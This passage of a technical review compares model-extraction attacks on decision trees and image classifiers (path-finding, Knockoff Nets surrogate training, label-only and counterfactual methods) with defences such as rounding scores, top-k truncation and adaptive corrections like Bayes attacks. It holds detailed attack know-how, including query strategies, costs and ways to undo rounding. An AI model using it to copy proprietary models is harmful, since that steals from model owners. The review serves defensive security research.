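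Wang and colleagues note that a provider can refuse incomplete queries. Without incomplete queries, the attack took 1.5 to 4.3 times as many queries on the seven trees other than Steak Survey.

For the live test, Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on the German Credit data, which classifies loan applicants by risk, offered it on BigML as a black box, and attacked it from a second account. The tree had 26 leaves, two of which shared a label and score. Both variants of the attack recovered all its paths exactly. The variant that sent only complete queries needed 1,722 of them and took 17 minutes, while the one that could leave features blank needed 1,150 and took under 11 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for BigML's responses. A model's owner sets the price per prediction, but BigML's minimum was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription.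 At that minimum, 1,150 queries cost between $0.12 and $5.75.

### How rounding hides a split

For example, a tree might decide on loans using an applicant's income (0 to 100) and age (18 to 80). It approves the loan if income is above 40. Otherwise, it tests whether the applicant is older than 30.

| Node | Inputs that stop there | Label | Score | Rounded to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Income blank | Approve | 0.7135 | 0.71 |
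| Age test | Income up to 40, age blank | Approve | 0.5521 | 0.55 |
| Leaf A | Income above 40 | Approve | 0.8417 | 0.84 |
| Leaf B | Income up to 40, age above 30 | Approve | 0.8432 | 0.84 |
| Leaf C | Income up to 40, age up to 30 | Refuse | 0.7906 | 0.79 |

Suppose the attacker can send only complete queries and starts with an income of 60 and an age of 50, which reaches leaf A. Changing the income to 0 leads to leaf B. With four decimals, the score changes from 0.8417 to 0.8432, so the attacker notices the split, explores leaf B and from there finds leaf C. With two decimals, both queries return "approve, 0.84". Changing the income to 100 or the age to 18 or 80 doesn't change the answer either, so the attack ends after five queries with a surrogate that approves everyone.

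Merging A and B alone would have been harmless, since both leaves lead to approval of the loan. The damage comes from missing leaf C, which the attacker could have found from this starting point only by noticing the move from A to B.

The attack could also have succeeded from a different starting input. From any input with an income of 40 or less, or an age of 30 or less, varying the income and age leads to leaf C and eventually to a surrogate that labels every applicant correctly. This requires a refinement that Tramèr and colleagues suggest. When an input returns a known identifier but doesn't meet the conditions already recorded for that leaf, the attacker treats it as belonging to a different leaf. If incomes and ages are spread evenly over their ranges, about 52% of random starting points would work, so an attacker could get around this collision by starting again from a few other inputs.

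The top-down attack copies the tree even when confidence scores have only two decimals. The attacker first leaves the age blank and finds that an income of 0 returns "approve, 0.55" and an income of 100 returns "approve, 0.84", which reveals the first split. The attacker then keeps the income low and varies the age, which reveals the second. The attacker never has to distinguish leaf A from leaf B.

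### The 2016 rounding test on trees

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the top-down attack on the classification trees with scores rounded to fewer than five decimals. The attacks on the IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance trees worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimals. On the other four trees, rounding to three or four decimals "severely" undermined the attack. Tramèr and colleagues give no agreement figures or query counts, so it is unclear how bad the surrogates were. They also don't report repeating the attack that uses only complete queries, which shared identifiers had already hindered more.

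Rounding to four decimals may have stopped some of these attacks, even though it had no effect on equation-solving. One likely reason is that a leaf returns the same rounded score for every input that reaches it, so an attacker cannot recover the missing digits. In a logistic regression, the score changes gradually with the input, so the attacker can average out the rounding errors or search for the point where the rounded score changes.

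Rounding confidence scores did not protect the two regression trees tested. Each leaf in these trees predicted a different number, so the prediction alone identified the leaf. The provider could also round the predictions, but customers would probably mind that more than rounded confidence scores.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the effect on classification trees to an increased chance that nodes share an identifier. That must be part of the explanation, but the number of shared identifiers poorly predicts whether the attack will fail. The Steak Survey tree had only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves before rounding, yet the top-down attack copied it perfectly. About half of the Email Importance tree's leaves would have needed new identifiers for all to be distinct, yet it was one of the two trees on which the attack best withstood rounding. The German Credit tree had 25 identifiers for 26 leaves,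 but rounding to three or four decimals was enough to protect it.

The Steak Survey tree probably had so many shared identifiers because its leaves were so small. Its data set had only 430 records, or about two per leaf. Leaves with the same label and the same number of records from each class get the same score at any precision. The IRS data had about 600 records per leaf and 51 possible labels, so both the labels and the scores helped distinguish its leaves.

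Which nodes share an identifier matters more. A collision near the root can hide a large part of the tree, while one between two neighboring leaves with the same label changes no prediction. Internal nodes may also be especially prone to collisions. Suppose a node's score is the share of its training records that have the predicted label. If a split sends 997 of a node's 1,000 records to one child, the node and that child will have almost the same score. If 700 of the parent's records and 698 of the child's have the predicted label, both scores are 0.700 at three decimals and differ only at the fourth. Tramèr and colleagues don't report which nodes collided, so their results don't show whether this was the problem.

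An attack that made fuller use of BigML's list of tested features might also have withstood rounding better, because an attacker can tell nodes apart by the list. In the invented tree, a query with a low income and no age returns a list of both features, while one with a high income returns a list with only income. The attacker could use this difference to find the first threshold without any scores. Tramèr and colleagues describe using the list only to find out which feature a node tests.

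### What labels alone would give the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone, so there is no label-only result to compare with their rounding test. They expected ordinary surrogate training to do badly because tree-learning algorithms choose splits one at a time and never revise them, so an early split that differs from the target's can change everything below it.

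An existing label-only method from learning theory can learn trees with yes/no features, but its worst-case number of queries grows with $2^{\text{depth}}$. For the Email Spam tree's depth of up to 29 tests on a path, that factor is over 500 million. If each leaf has a distinct identifier, the worst case for yes/no features grows only with the number of leaves times the number of features. Both are worst-case bounds, and real trees may need far fewer queries.

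*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* later measured a label-only attack on four decision trees. The attacker generates random inputs and repeatedly trains a tree on the labels collected so far. For each new input, the attack compares this tree with the best alternative that would give the input a different label. The attacker queries the classifier if both trees fit the existing labels about equally well, and usually skips the query if the alternative is clearly worse.

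| Target tree | Path-finding queries | Label-only queries | Target accuracy | Label-only surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| GSS (happiness survey) | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

On the two largest jobs, the label-only attack took about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. At BigML's minimum prices, the Adult attack would cost $24 to $1,221 with labels alone, compared with $1.83 to $92 with path-finding. Losing the scores could therefore matter more when copying a large tree than when copying a softmax model, which cost less than $3 to copy even with labels alone.

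The comparison is only a rough guide, because path-finding aims for an exact copy, while the label-only attack was judged on its surrogate's accuracy. The difference matters in the Steak result, where the surrogate was 21 percentage points more accurate than the target and so must have disagreed with it on at least 21% of the test inputs.

### Later attacks on trees and forests

Researchers have published little on copying decision trees since 2016. Wang and colleagues found "only a few works" on the subject, and the papers presenting the later attacks described here report no tests on rounded scores.

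*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test. It evaluated earlier attacks when the service did not return the detailed outputs they rely on. The copies were often poor, and some attacks did not work at all. This supports the view that detailed outputs matter for copying trees. But those outputs include explanations and answers to incomplete queries as well as scores, so the finding doesn't show what rounding alone would achieve.

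Other attacks replace the scores with explanations. On a tree trained on the Adult data, the attack by Oksuz and colleagues reached 93.7% agreement with 1,000 queries. That is about an eighteenth of the queries that path-finding took, for a worse copy. (Their comparison credits the earlier label-only attack with perfect agreement, but its own paper reports only accuracy.)

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) obtained exact copies using a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which is the nearest input that would receive a different label. Suppose the attacker asks about the point (0.5, 0.5) and the service returns (0.5, 0.4). The second feature must have a threshold at 0.4, so the attacker divides the input space there and asks about the middle of each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label. The method never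 uses a score, and it copied single trees perfectly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. However, it requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies, which is much more help than most prediction services give.

Khouna and colleagues also made exact copies of random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Path-finding doesn't apply to forests, because the service returns the combined prediction without identifying the leaf reached in each tree. Oksuz and colleagues used 1,000 queries with labels and explanations to make a copy that agreed almost perfectly with a forest that classified crops.

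Tramèr and colleagues suspected that forests would be harder to copy than single trees, but did not test any forests. Rounding might well hide more in a forest. If the service averages the scores of 100 trees, moving to a different leaf in one of them changes the average by at most 0.01, which rounding to one decimal will often hide. But an attacker who trains a surrogate on the scores doesn't need to see each of these small changes, so rounding could protect much less against that kind of attack. Its effect is just as uncertain for boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees trained to correct one another's errors. Khouna and colleagues' theory covers these ensembles, but they did not run experiments on them.

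## Returning only the top few classes

Equation-solving and path-finding work only on simple models. Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and attackers copy them by surrogate training, which doesn't need exact scores or a score for every class. Top-k truncation hinders surrogate training only if the surrogate learns noticeably less from a few scores than from all of them.

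### How a surrogate learns from scores

In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, in *Knockoff Nets*, set out a version of this attack that later papers often use to test defences. The attacker needs a large set of unlabeled images, which need not resemble the target's own training data. The attacker also needs a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker sends each image to the target and stores the returned scores, then trains the network to minimise the cross-entropy

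$$L = -\sum_i t_i \ln q_i,$$

averaged over the images. Here $t_i$ is the soft label's entry for class $i$, taken from the target's answer, and $q_i$ is the surrogate's own score for that class.

Differentiating $L$ with respect to the surrogate's logit for class $i$ gives $Sq_i - t_i$, where $S$ is the sum of the soft label's entries. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so an image pushes the logit for class $i$ by an amount proportional to

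$$t_i - S q_i.$$

Full scores sum to 1, so the push they produce is the target's score minus the surrogate's, which is zero once the two match.

Companies use the same procedure, called knowledge distillation, to compress their own large models into small ones. An attacker lacks the owner's logits and true labels but can still make a very good copy. When Orekondy and colleagues queried a Caltech256 target with its own training images, the surrogate reached 82.6% accuracy, against 78.8% for the target. They attributed the improvement to the soft labels, which make a network less likely to become too certain about individual training examples.

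### A five-class example

Suppose a target gives a photograph of a husky these scores: husky 0.60, wolf 0.25, fox 0.10, cat 0.04 and truck 0.01. From the label alone, a surrogate can learn only that the picture shows a husky. From the scores, it can also learn that the picture looks a good deal like a wolf, slightly like a fox and hardly at all like a truck. It therefore learns something about wolves from a picture that contains none. (This helps to explain why the surrogates in *Knockoff Nets* recognised many test images from classes that were absent from their query images.)

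The table shows the soft label the attacker ends up with under each restriction, and the push on each logit if the surrogate starts by giving every class a score of 0.20. All numbers are in the order husky, wolf, fox, cat, truck.

| Returned scores | Soft label | Push on each logit |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | +0.40, +0.05, −0.10, −0.16, −0.19 |
| Top 2, rest set to zero | 0.60, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | +0.43, +0.08, −0.17, −0.17, −0.17 |
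| Top 2, rescaled | 0.71, 0.29, 0, 0, 0 | +0.51, +0.09, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |
| Top 2, remainder shared equally | 0.60, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.40, +0.05, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 |
| Top 1, rest set to zero | 0.60, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.48, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 |
| Top 1, remainder shared equally | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.40, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Top 1, rescaled, or label only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.80, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |

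Only the full scores distinguish the fox from the cat and the truck. The top two scores still teach the surrogate that the picture resembles a wolf, but with only the top score, it learns to treat "wolf" and "truck" as equally unlikely.

Rescaling a single score turns it into 1, so top-1 truncation with rescaling is equivalent to label-only access. Setting the missing scores to zero instead multiplies each rescaled push by $S$, which is 0.85 for two classes here and 0.60 for one. Both treatments lead the surrogate toward the same scores (0.71 for husky and 0.29 for wolf in the top-2 case), and differ only in that zeros give less weight to images on which the top classes hold little of the total. Sharing the remainder equally among the missing classes keeps the returned scores at their true values, but treats a truck as just as likely as a fox.

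An attacker could avoid guessing by treating the missing classes as a group. In the top-2 case, the loss for this image would be

$$-0.60 \ln q_{\text{husky}} - 0.25 \ln q_{\text{wolf}} - 0.15 \ln (q_{\text{fox}} + q_{\text{cat}} + q_{\text{truck}}).$$

This is smallest when the surrogate gives the three missing classes a total of 0.15, however it divides that amount. Images on which foxes or trucks reach the top two can then determine how the surrogate divides it. The method needs the true scores, because an attacker can't tell from rescaled scores how large the remainder was.

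### The truncation test in *Knockoff Nets*

Orekondy and colleagues tested both truncation and rounding on their Caltech256 target. The attacker sent up to 40,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The service returned either the scores for the top one, two or five classes, all 256 scores rounded to one, two or three decimals, or only the label. When the service returned only the top scores, the attacker set the missing ones to zero and did not rescale the rest.

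The paper plots accuracy against the number of queries. For several settings it also states the surrogate's accuracy as a fraction of what full scores gave:

| Service returns | Accuracy relative to full scores | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, two decimals | 0.99 | 4–6% |
| Top 5 | 0.96 | 17–25% |
| Top 2 | 0.91 | 38–56% |
| Label only | 0.76–0.84 | 100% |

The shares are ranges because the label-only fraction varied with the number of queries, and approximate because Orekondy and colleagues don't say which query budget the other fractions refer to. In absolute terms, a surrogate trained on full scores from 60,000 queries reached 75.4%. If full scores give about 75%, two decimals give about 74%, the top five classes 72%, the top two 68%, and labels alone between 57% and 63%.

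Returning the top five of 256 classes gave most of the benefit that full scores have over labels alone, and returning the top two gave about half. The paper reports no fraction for $k=1$. With zeros for the missing classes, this amounts to training on labels with more weight on the confident ones, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better than label-only access.

Rounding scores to two decimals hindered the attacker less than returning only the top five classes. The likely reason is that the query images mostly showed things the target had never learned to recognise, so it spread its scores across many classes. In one example printed by Orekondy and colleagues, a photograph received 0.28 for "Buddha", 0.09 for "Minotaur" and 0.09 for "dog", and the other 253 classes shared the remaining 0.54. Since the fourth and fifth classes can't have scored more than the third, top-5 truncation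 would have dropped at least a third of the total. Rounding to two decimals would have kept every class that scored 0.005 or more.

This test used one target and one collection of query images, and its attacker was not very adaptive. The attacker knew the true top scores, and therefore the total probability of the missing classes, but trained the surrogate as if those classes had zero probability. Spreading the remaining probability across the missing classes, or treating them as a group, might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The attacker in *ES Attack* does spread the remaining probability, and most countermeasures were ineffective against that attack.

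### Tests that compared only full scores and labels

Several later papers measured the effect of withholding all the scores but did not try intermediate values of $k$. Their results are still useful because no value of $k$ will help the provider if labels alone give as good a surrogate as full scores.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the *Knockoff Nets* attack on five targets, querying them with ImageNet photographs. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) proposed a defence that alters scores without changing the label, and included undefended targets for comparison. Its attacker had all 50,000 of the target's training images, but not the true labels.

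| Test | Target | Classes | Full scores | Labels only | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atli and colleagues | Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| Atli and colleagues | Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| Atli and colleagues | Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |
| Atli and colleagues | CIFAR10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
| Atli and colleagues | Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |
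| Ullah and Khojasteh | CIFAR100 | 100 | 47.3% | 47.0% | 0.3 |
| Ullah and Khojasteh | CIFAR10 | 10 | 81.4% | 81.6% | −0.1 |

The results of Atli and colleagues need some care. They describe the loss on CIFAR10 as low or zero, but by their own figures it is 17.5 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report different accuracies for surrogates trained on full scores (88.2% on CIFAR10, 70.9% on birds and 53.5% on eye disease) and don't explain the difference. The eye disease accuracy is lower than the label-only result. The two full-score results for CIFAR10 differ by 17.1 points, about as much as the loss attributed to withholding the scores. The loss is clearly larger than this unexplained variation only on Caltech256 and the birds.

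Even on Caltech256, the loss depends heavily on the attack. Copies trained on labels alone reached 0.61 of the accuracy of copies trained on full scores in this test, 0.76 to 0.84 in *Knockoff Nets*, and 0.87 in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

Atli and colleagues also argue that attacks will probably do worse against commercial services that return only the top 10 or 20 of thousands of labels. They may be right, but a label-only test is poor evidence for this, because in *Knockoff Nets* the attacker lost 16% to 24% of the full-score accuracy with label-only access and just 4% with top-5 truncation. But five classes are a much larger share of 256 than 20 are of 10,000, so the *Knockoff Nets* result doesn't show whether they are right either.

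### When the lower scores matter

Atli and colleagues attribute their results to the number of classes, because a single label leaves out more information when there are more classes. Their two largest losses came from the two targets with at least 200 classes, but their traffic-sign target lost much less than CIFAR10 despite having more than four times as many classes. Ullah and Khojasteh's 100-class target lost almost nothing. The number of classes limits how much information a service can hide by truncating, but the hidden scores may have contained very little to begin with.

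Ullah and Khojasteh found that their target models' median top score was above 0.99999 on CIFAR10, 0.9996 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and 0.994 on CIFAR100. For the median CIFAR100 image, the other 99 classes therefore shared 0.006, and dropping them all would change the training gradient on any of the copy's logits by at most about 0.006. But on 13.4% of CIFAR100 images, the two highest logits were less than 1 apart, so the second-highest score was more than a third of the highest. The same was true of only 2.4% of CIFAR10 images.

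Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR100, but its target model gave more peaked scores. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to the strength of the model, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, and conclude that model quality determines how peaked the scores are, not the number of classes. Three models are not much evidence for a general rule. Still, anyone choosing $k$ can measure how peaked the scores are rather than guess from the number of classes.

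Another experiment in the same paper varied how peaked the scores were while keeping the target fixed. Dividing all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax flattens the scores without changing the label. At $T=4$, the median top score on CIFAR100 fell to 0.42 and the surrogate's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. The same setting added 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR10, reaching a median top score of 0.42 took $T=10$ and lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 5.2 points. Evidently, the scores below the top one held useful information on CIFAR100 but were too small for the surrogate to learn it without flattening, while those on CIFAR10 held no such information.

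An attacker with precise scores doesn't need the provider to flatten them. Raising each score to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives exactly the vector that the target would have returned at that $T$:

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Flattening with $T=4$ turns scores of 0.994, 0.004 and 0.002 into 0.68, 0.17 and 0.14. The attacker could therefore have gained the extra 4.7 points on CIFAR100 by flattening the scores, and the advantage of full scores over labels there would have been about 5 points instead of 0.3. Rounding to two decimals would prevent this, because the same three scores become 0.99, 0.00 and 0.00, which leaves nothing to flatten. Returning only the top class and its score would also prevent it, if there are enough classes that the attacker can't work out how the remainder is divided among them. When a target's scores are very peaked, restricting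 them may thus do little against a simple attacker but more against one who flattens them, whereas defences usually work better against simple attackers.

How peaked the scores are also depends on the query images. In the table's two CIFAR10 results, an attacker given only labels lost 17.5 points when querying with ImageNet photographs and nothing when querying with the target's own training images. Networks tend to give their most peaked scores to images they were trained on, so in the second case the label contained nearly all the information in the scores. An image from elsewhere may resemble several classes slightly and none well, as with the supposed Buddha. The label is then just one of several poor descriptions, and much of the useful information is in the lower scores. The tests differ in other ways, including the networks and the number of queries, so the images may not explain the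 whole difference. Atli and colleagues' figure for CIFAR10 is also doubtful.

The overlap between the target's classes and the attacker's images seems to matter in a similar way. According to Orekondy and colleagues, 108 of the 256 classes in Caltech256 also occur in ImageNet, but only 2 of the 200 bird species do. In Atli and colleagues' tests, labels alone gave 0.61 of the full-score accuracy on Caltech256 and only 0.33 on the birds. The traffic signs are an exception, because none of their classes occur in ImageNet and labels were almost as good as scores. Even with full scores, copying works poorly when the attacker's images are too far from the task. When Atli and colleagues used eye scans to query the other four targets, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

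The surrogate's prior training also matters. In one of Orekondy and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, with 50,000 queries and full scores, prior training on another task raised the surrogate's accuracy from 46.5% to 78.9%. That gain is larger than the loss any value of $k$ could have caused in their Caltech256 test. Prior training probably also makes the lower scores less important, because a network that already recognises fur and wheels has less to learn from each answer. But the lower scores still matter, since the surrogates that lost 27 and 37 points in Atli and colleagues' tests had all started from ImageNet training. None of these experiments restricted the scores both with and without prior training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

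### Lost accuracy as extra queries

A provider may care less about the few points of accuracy a copy loses than about how many more queries an attacker needs to recover them. If a graph plots the copy's accuracy against the number of queries, with one curve for full scores and one for only the top few classes, the number of extra queries is the horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy.

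Another of Orekondy and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate of how many more queries an attacker needs to make up for top-k truncation. With full scores, one attack on their bird classifier reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries and 74.7% with 60,000. A sixth of the queries therefore gave 0.91 of the accuracy, the same fraction that top-2 truncation left on Caltech256. If the curves of accuracy against queries have similar shapes, an attacker who gets only the top two scores needs about six times as many queries to match one who gets full scores. If accuracy also rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries, top-5 truncation would require a little over twice as many queries as full scores, and two-decimal rounding about 1.25 times as many.

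These multiples could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because they come from applying one target's curve to another. They are probably too low for attackers who already have a large budget, because accuracy levels off and the last few points take the most queries. But they give a rough idea of the cost. Image services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries at the time, so 40,000 queries cost $40 to $80 and six times as many cost $240 to $480.

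The loss from label-only access is harder to express as a number of extra queries. In the Caltech256 test, labels gave at most 0.84 of the full-score accuracy at every budget up to 40,000 queries. Estimating how many more queries would make up that loss would require extrapolating far beyond the data.

The attacker can also save queries by choosing images better. The attack on the bird classifier learned from its queries which kinds of images were worth sending. An attacker who chose at random from the same pool needed 60,000 queries to reach 68.3%, six times as many. The attack judged each image only by the difference between the two highest scores, so this method would work just as well under top-2 truncation and could roughly cancel the truncation's effect, but it would not work with labels alone. However, the pool contained the target's own training images. With a public collection that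 did not, the saving was much smaller, at best about a third of the queries in the case that Orekondy and colleagues single out.

When an attacker can make millions of queries, the choice of attack can matter more than whether the target returns full scores or only labels. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on undefended targets, both of which synthesise their own queries. DFME uses full scores, and DFMS-HL uses only labels. The table shows the results for the best of three surrogate architectures.

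| Target | Target accuracy | Full scores (DFME) | Labels only (DFMS-HL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.9% | 87.4%, 20 million queries | 84.7%, 8 million queries |
| CIFAR100 | 76.7% | 58.7%, 200 million queries | 72.6%, 10 million queries |

The attacks differ in more than the scores they use, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. It does show that the result of one full-score attack can badly underestimate what an attacker with full scores could achieve. On CIFAR100, switching to DFMS-HL would have given that attacker a much better copy with a twentieth of the queries, for $10,000 to $20,000 at the prices above. Truncating or withholding the scores would not have affected DFMS-HL.

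## Rounding to one decimal and attackers who correct for it

In *Knockoff Nets*, rounding to two decimals lowered the surrogates' accuracy by only about 1%. Rounding to one decimal is ten times coarser, and few providers could go further and still return useful scores. Tang and colleagues tested one-decimal rounding in 2024 as one of several defences they compared with their own. Some of their attackers trained on the rounded scores as received, while others first tried to recover the original scores.

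### One decimal without any correction

The four targets were image classifiers trained on Caltech256, CUB200, CIFAR100 and CIFAR10. The first two datasets have many classes, with CUB200 covering 200 bird species. Each surrogate was pretrained on ImageNet and had the same architecture as its target. The shared architecture favours the attacker, who would normally have to guess it. Cheng and colleagues found that surrogates did best when the two architectures matched.

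The attacker queried the target with one of two sets of images. One was 50,000 photographs from ImageNet or, for the CIFAR targets, from Tiny-ImageNet. The other started with 1,000 photographs and grew as the attacker added synthetic images. To make these, the attacker trained a surrogate on the target's answers so far and altered the images to push the surrogate toward randomly chosen classes. The attacker then sent the altered images to the target and repeated the cycle.

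The table shows surrogate accuracy when the attacker trained on the answers as they came:

| Query images | Target | Full scores | One decimal | Labels only | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Caltech256 | 83.00% | 79.53% | 72.47% | 33% |
| Natural | CUB200 | 71.28% | 63.27% | 49.10% | 36% |
| Natural | CIFAR100 | 65.96% | 63.59% | 55.54% | 23% |
| Natural | CIFAR10 | 87.32% | 86.91% | 83.51% | 11% |
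| Synthetic | Caltech256 | 63.16% | 44.92% | 29.86% | 55% |
| Synthetic | CUB200 | 28.48% | 10.72% | 11.48% | 104% |
| Synthetic | CIFAR100 | 40.52% | 35.55% | 22.57% | 28% |
| Synthetic | CIFAR10 | 75.50% | 73.38% | 62.55% | 16% |

With natural images, the surrogate lost 8.0 points to rounding on the birds but only 0.4 on CIFAR10. The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. Rounding to one decimal turns every score below 0.05 into zero, and a target with 200 classes has many more scores that small. If all the scores in an answer round to zero, a surrogate trained on them learns nothing from that query, because $t_i$ and $S$ in the push $t_i - Sq_i$ are both zero.

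On Caltech256, the surrogate kept 96% of the accuracy it would have had with full scores. Orekondy and colleagues reported the same fraction for returning the top five classes, although they used a different target and surrogate.

Rounding did more damage when the attacker used synthetic images, probably because the attacker uses the surrogate to help choose the next queries. A surrogate trained on poor answers leads to poor choices of images, which make the next surrogate worse. But a provider can't count on the attacker using synthetic images. On all four targets, natural images with rounded scores gave a better surrogate than synthetic images with full scores.

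### Working back to the original scores

An adaptive attacker who receives a rounded answer can estimate the original scores by averaging all the score vectors that would have produced that answer, weighted by how likely the target is to return each one. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. Tang and colleagues call an attack that uses it a Bayes attack.

Suppose a three-class target computes the scores [0.87, 0.10, 0.03], and the service returns [0.9, 0.1, 0.0]. The attacker knows that the first score was between 0.85 and 0.95, the second between 0.05 and 0.15, and the third below 0.05, and that the three summed to 1. If all vectors that meet these conditions are equally likely, their average is [0.889, 0.089, 0.022]. Using this average instead of the rounded scores reduces the sum of the absolute errors from 0.06 to about 0.04. The third score, which the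 service had rounded to zero, improves the most.

The gain is often smaller. If the service had returned [0.6, 0.3, 0.1], the average of the possible vectors would have been exactly the same, because they lie symmetrically around it. A score equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 0.1 has a root-mean-square difference from the midpoint of $0.1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.029, and no calculation can remove that uncertainty.

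Tang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. For $N$ answers with $C$ scores each, let $Y$ be the original scores, $\hat Y$ the returned ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde Y - Y\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right),$$

where the conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the original scores remain to someone who has seen the answers. (Strictly, one should leave out one score per answer, because the others determine it.) A defence that leaves more uncertainty therefore forces a larger error on every attacker, however clever the correction.

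To improve on the simple average, the attacker needs to know which score vectors the target tends to produce. The attacker can estimate this by collecting vectors from other models, rounding each one, and averaging the originals of those that match the target's rounded answer. Suppose three collected vectors round to [0.9, 0.1, 0.0]: [0.88, 0.09, 0.03], [0.91, 0.06, 0.03] and [0.86, 0.12, 0.02]. Their average is [0.883, 0.090, 0.027], which reduces the total error to 0.027. But this helps only if the collected vectors resemble the target's. If the other models were more confident than the target and the matches averaged [0.94, 0.055, 0.005], the error would be 0.14, more than twice what it was without correction.

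Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, replaced the lookup with a neural network. The attacker trains several small models, called shadow models, and applies the service's restriction to their scores. The network then learns to reverse the restriction from pairs of restricted and original scores. In the version that Tang and colleagues tested, 20 shadow models supplied a million pairs. The full attack also includes a step for inferring which defence a service uses, as does the attack in *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024). Against rounding, the attacker can skip that step and count the decimals instead.

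The attacker can also average the answers to several cropped or flipped copies of each image, as with labels alone. This needs no knowledge of the target's scores. Suppose the original image scores 0.34 for "bird", which the service returns as 0.3. If three altered copies score 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37, the service returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.333. The method works because the alterations push some scores across a rounding boundary. They also add error, since cropping can make a picture look less like a bird.

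The copies must differ, since an exact repeat returns the same rounded answer. Noise that the service redraws for each query gives less protection. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added such noise to a CIFAR100 classifier and reduced surrogate accuracy from 60.5% to 50.0%, but averaging 16 answers per image brought it back to 60.4%. When the noise depended only on the image, so that repeats returned the same answer, surrogate accuracy was still only 50.3% after 16 repeats. Rounding also resists exact repeats, but altered copies of an image get around both defenses.

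### What the corrections recovered

Tang and colleagues combined each method with the natural query images. They called their practical version of the Bayes attack "partial" because it used a million sampled vectors instead of all possible ones. They also tested a stronger form of D-DAE, whose network they trained on those samples instead of the shadow models' scores. The accuracies below are for scores rounded to one decimal, except in the last two rows.

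| Attack | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.53% | 63.27% | 63.59% | 86.91% |
| Averaging over altered copies | 78.75% | 59.27% | 64.71% | 87.37% |
| D-DAE | 75.20% | 46.10% | 62.68% | 86.96% |
| D-DAE with the Bayes attack's samples | 79.59% | 63.91% | 63.42% | 86.93% |
| Partial Bayes attack | 81.76% | 66.33% | 64.83% | 86.70% |
| Best attack with full scores | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.86% |
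| Best attack with labels only | 75.81% | 53.33% | 61.19% | 86.16% |

The partial Bayes attack recovered 2.2 of the 3.5 points that the surrogate had lost to rounding on Caltech256, and 3.1 of the 8.0 on CUB200. With the best attack at each level of access, rounding caused about 17% of the drop from full scores to labels only on Caltech256 ((83.00 − 81.76)/(83.00 − 75.81)) and about 28% on CUB200. Without correction, the shares were 33% and 36%. Agreement between surrogate and target gives similar results. With the best attacks on Caltech256, it was 87.94% with full scores, 86.16% with rounding and 78.39% with labels only, a share of 19%. The share on CUB200 was 32%.

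Most of the other corrections did little or made things worse. On the bird dataset, D-DAE produced a surrogate 17 points worse than the one trained on the uncorrected scores, and 3 points worse than one trained on labels alone. Tang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The likely cause, as in the three-class example, is that the shadow models' scores did not resemble the target's. Replacing them with samples near the target's own scores raised the result from 46.10% to 63.91%.

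Averaging over altered copies helped on the CIFAR targets but not on the other two, where it also lowered accuracy with full scores. On those two, the error from altering the images evidently outweighed any gain in precision. With labels alone, the method helped on all four targets and gave the best result on each, because a single label contains so little information that even a rough estimate for the other classes helps.

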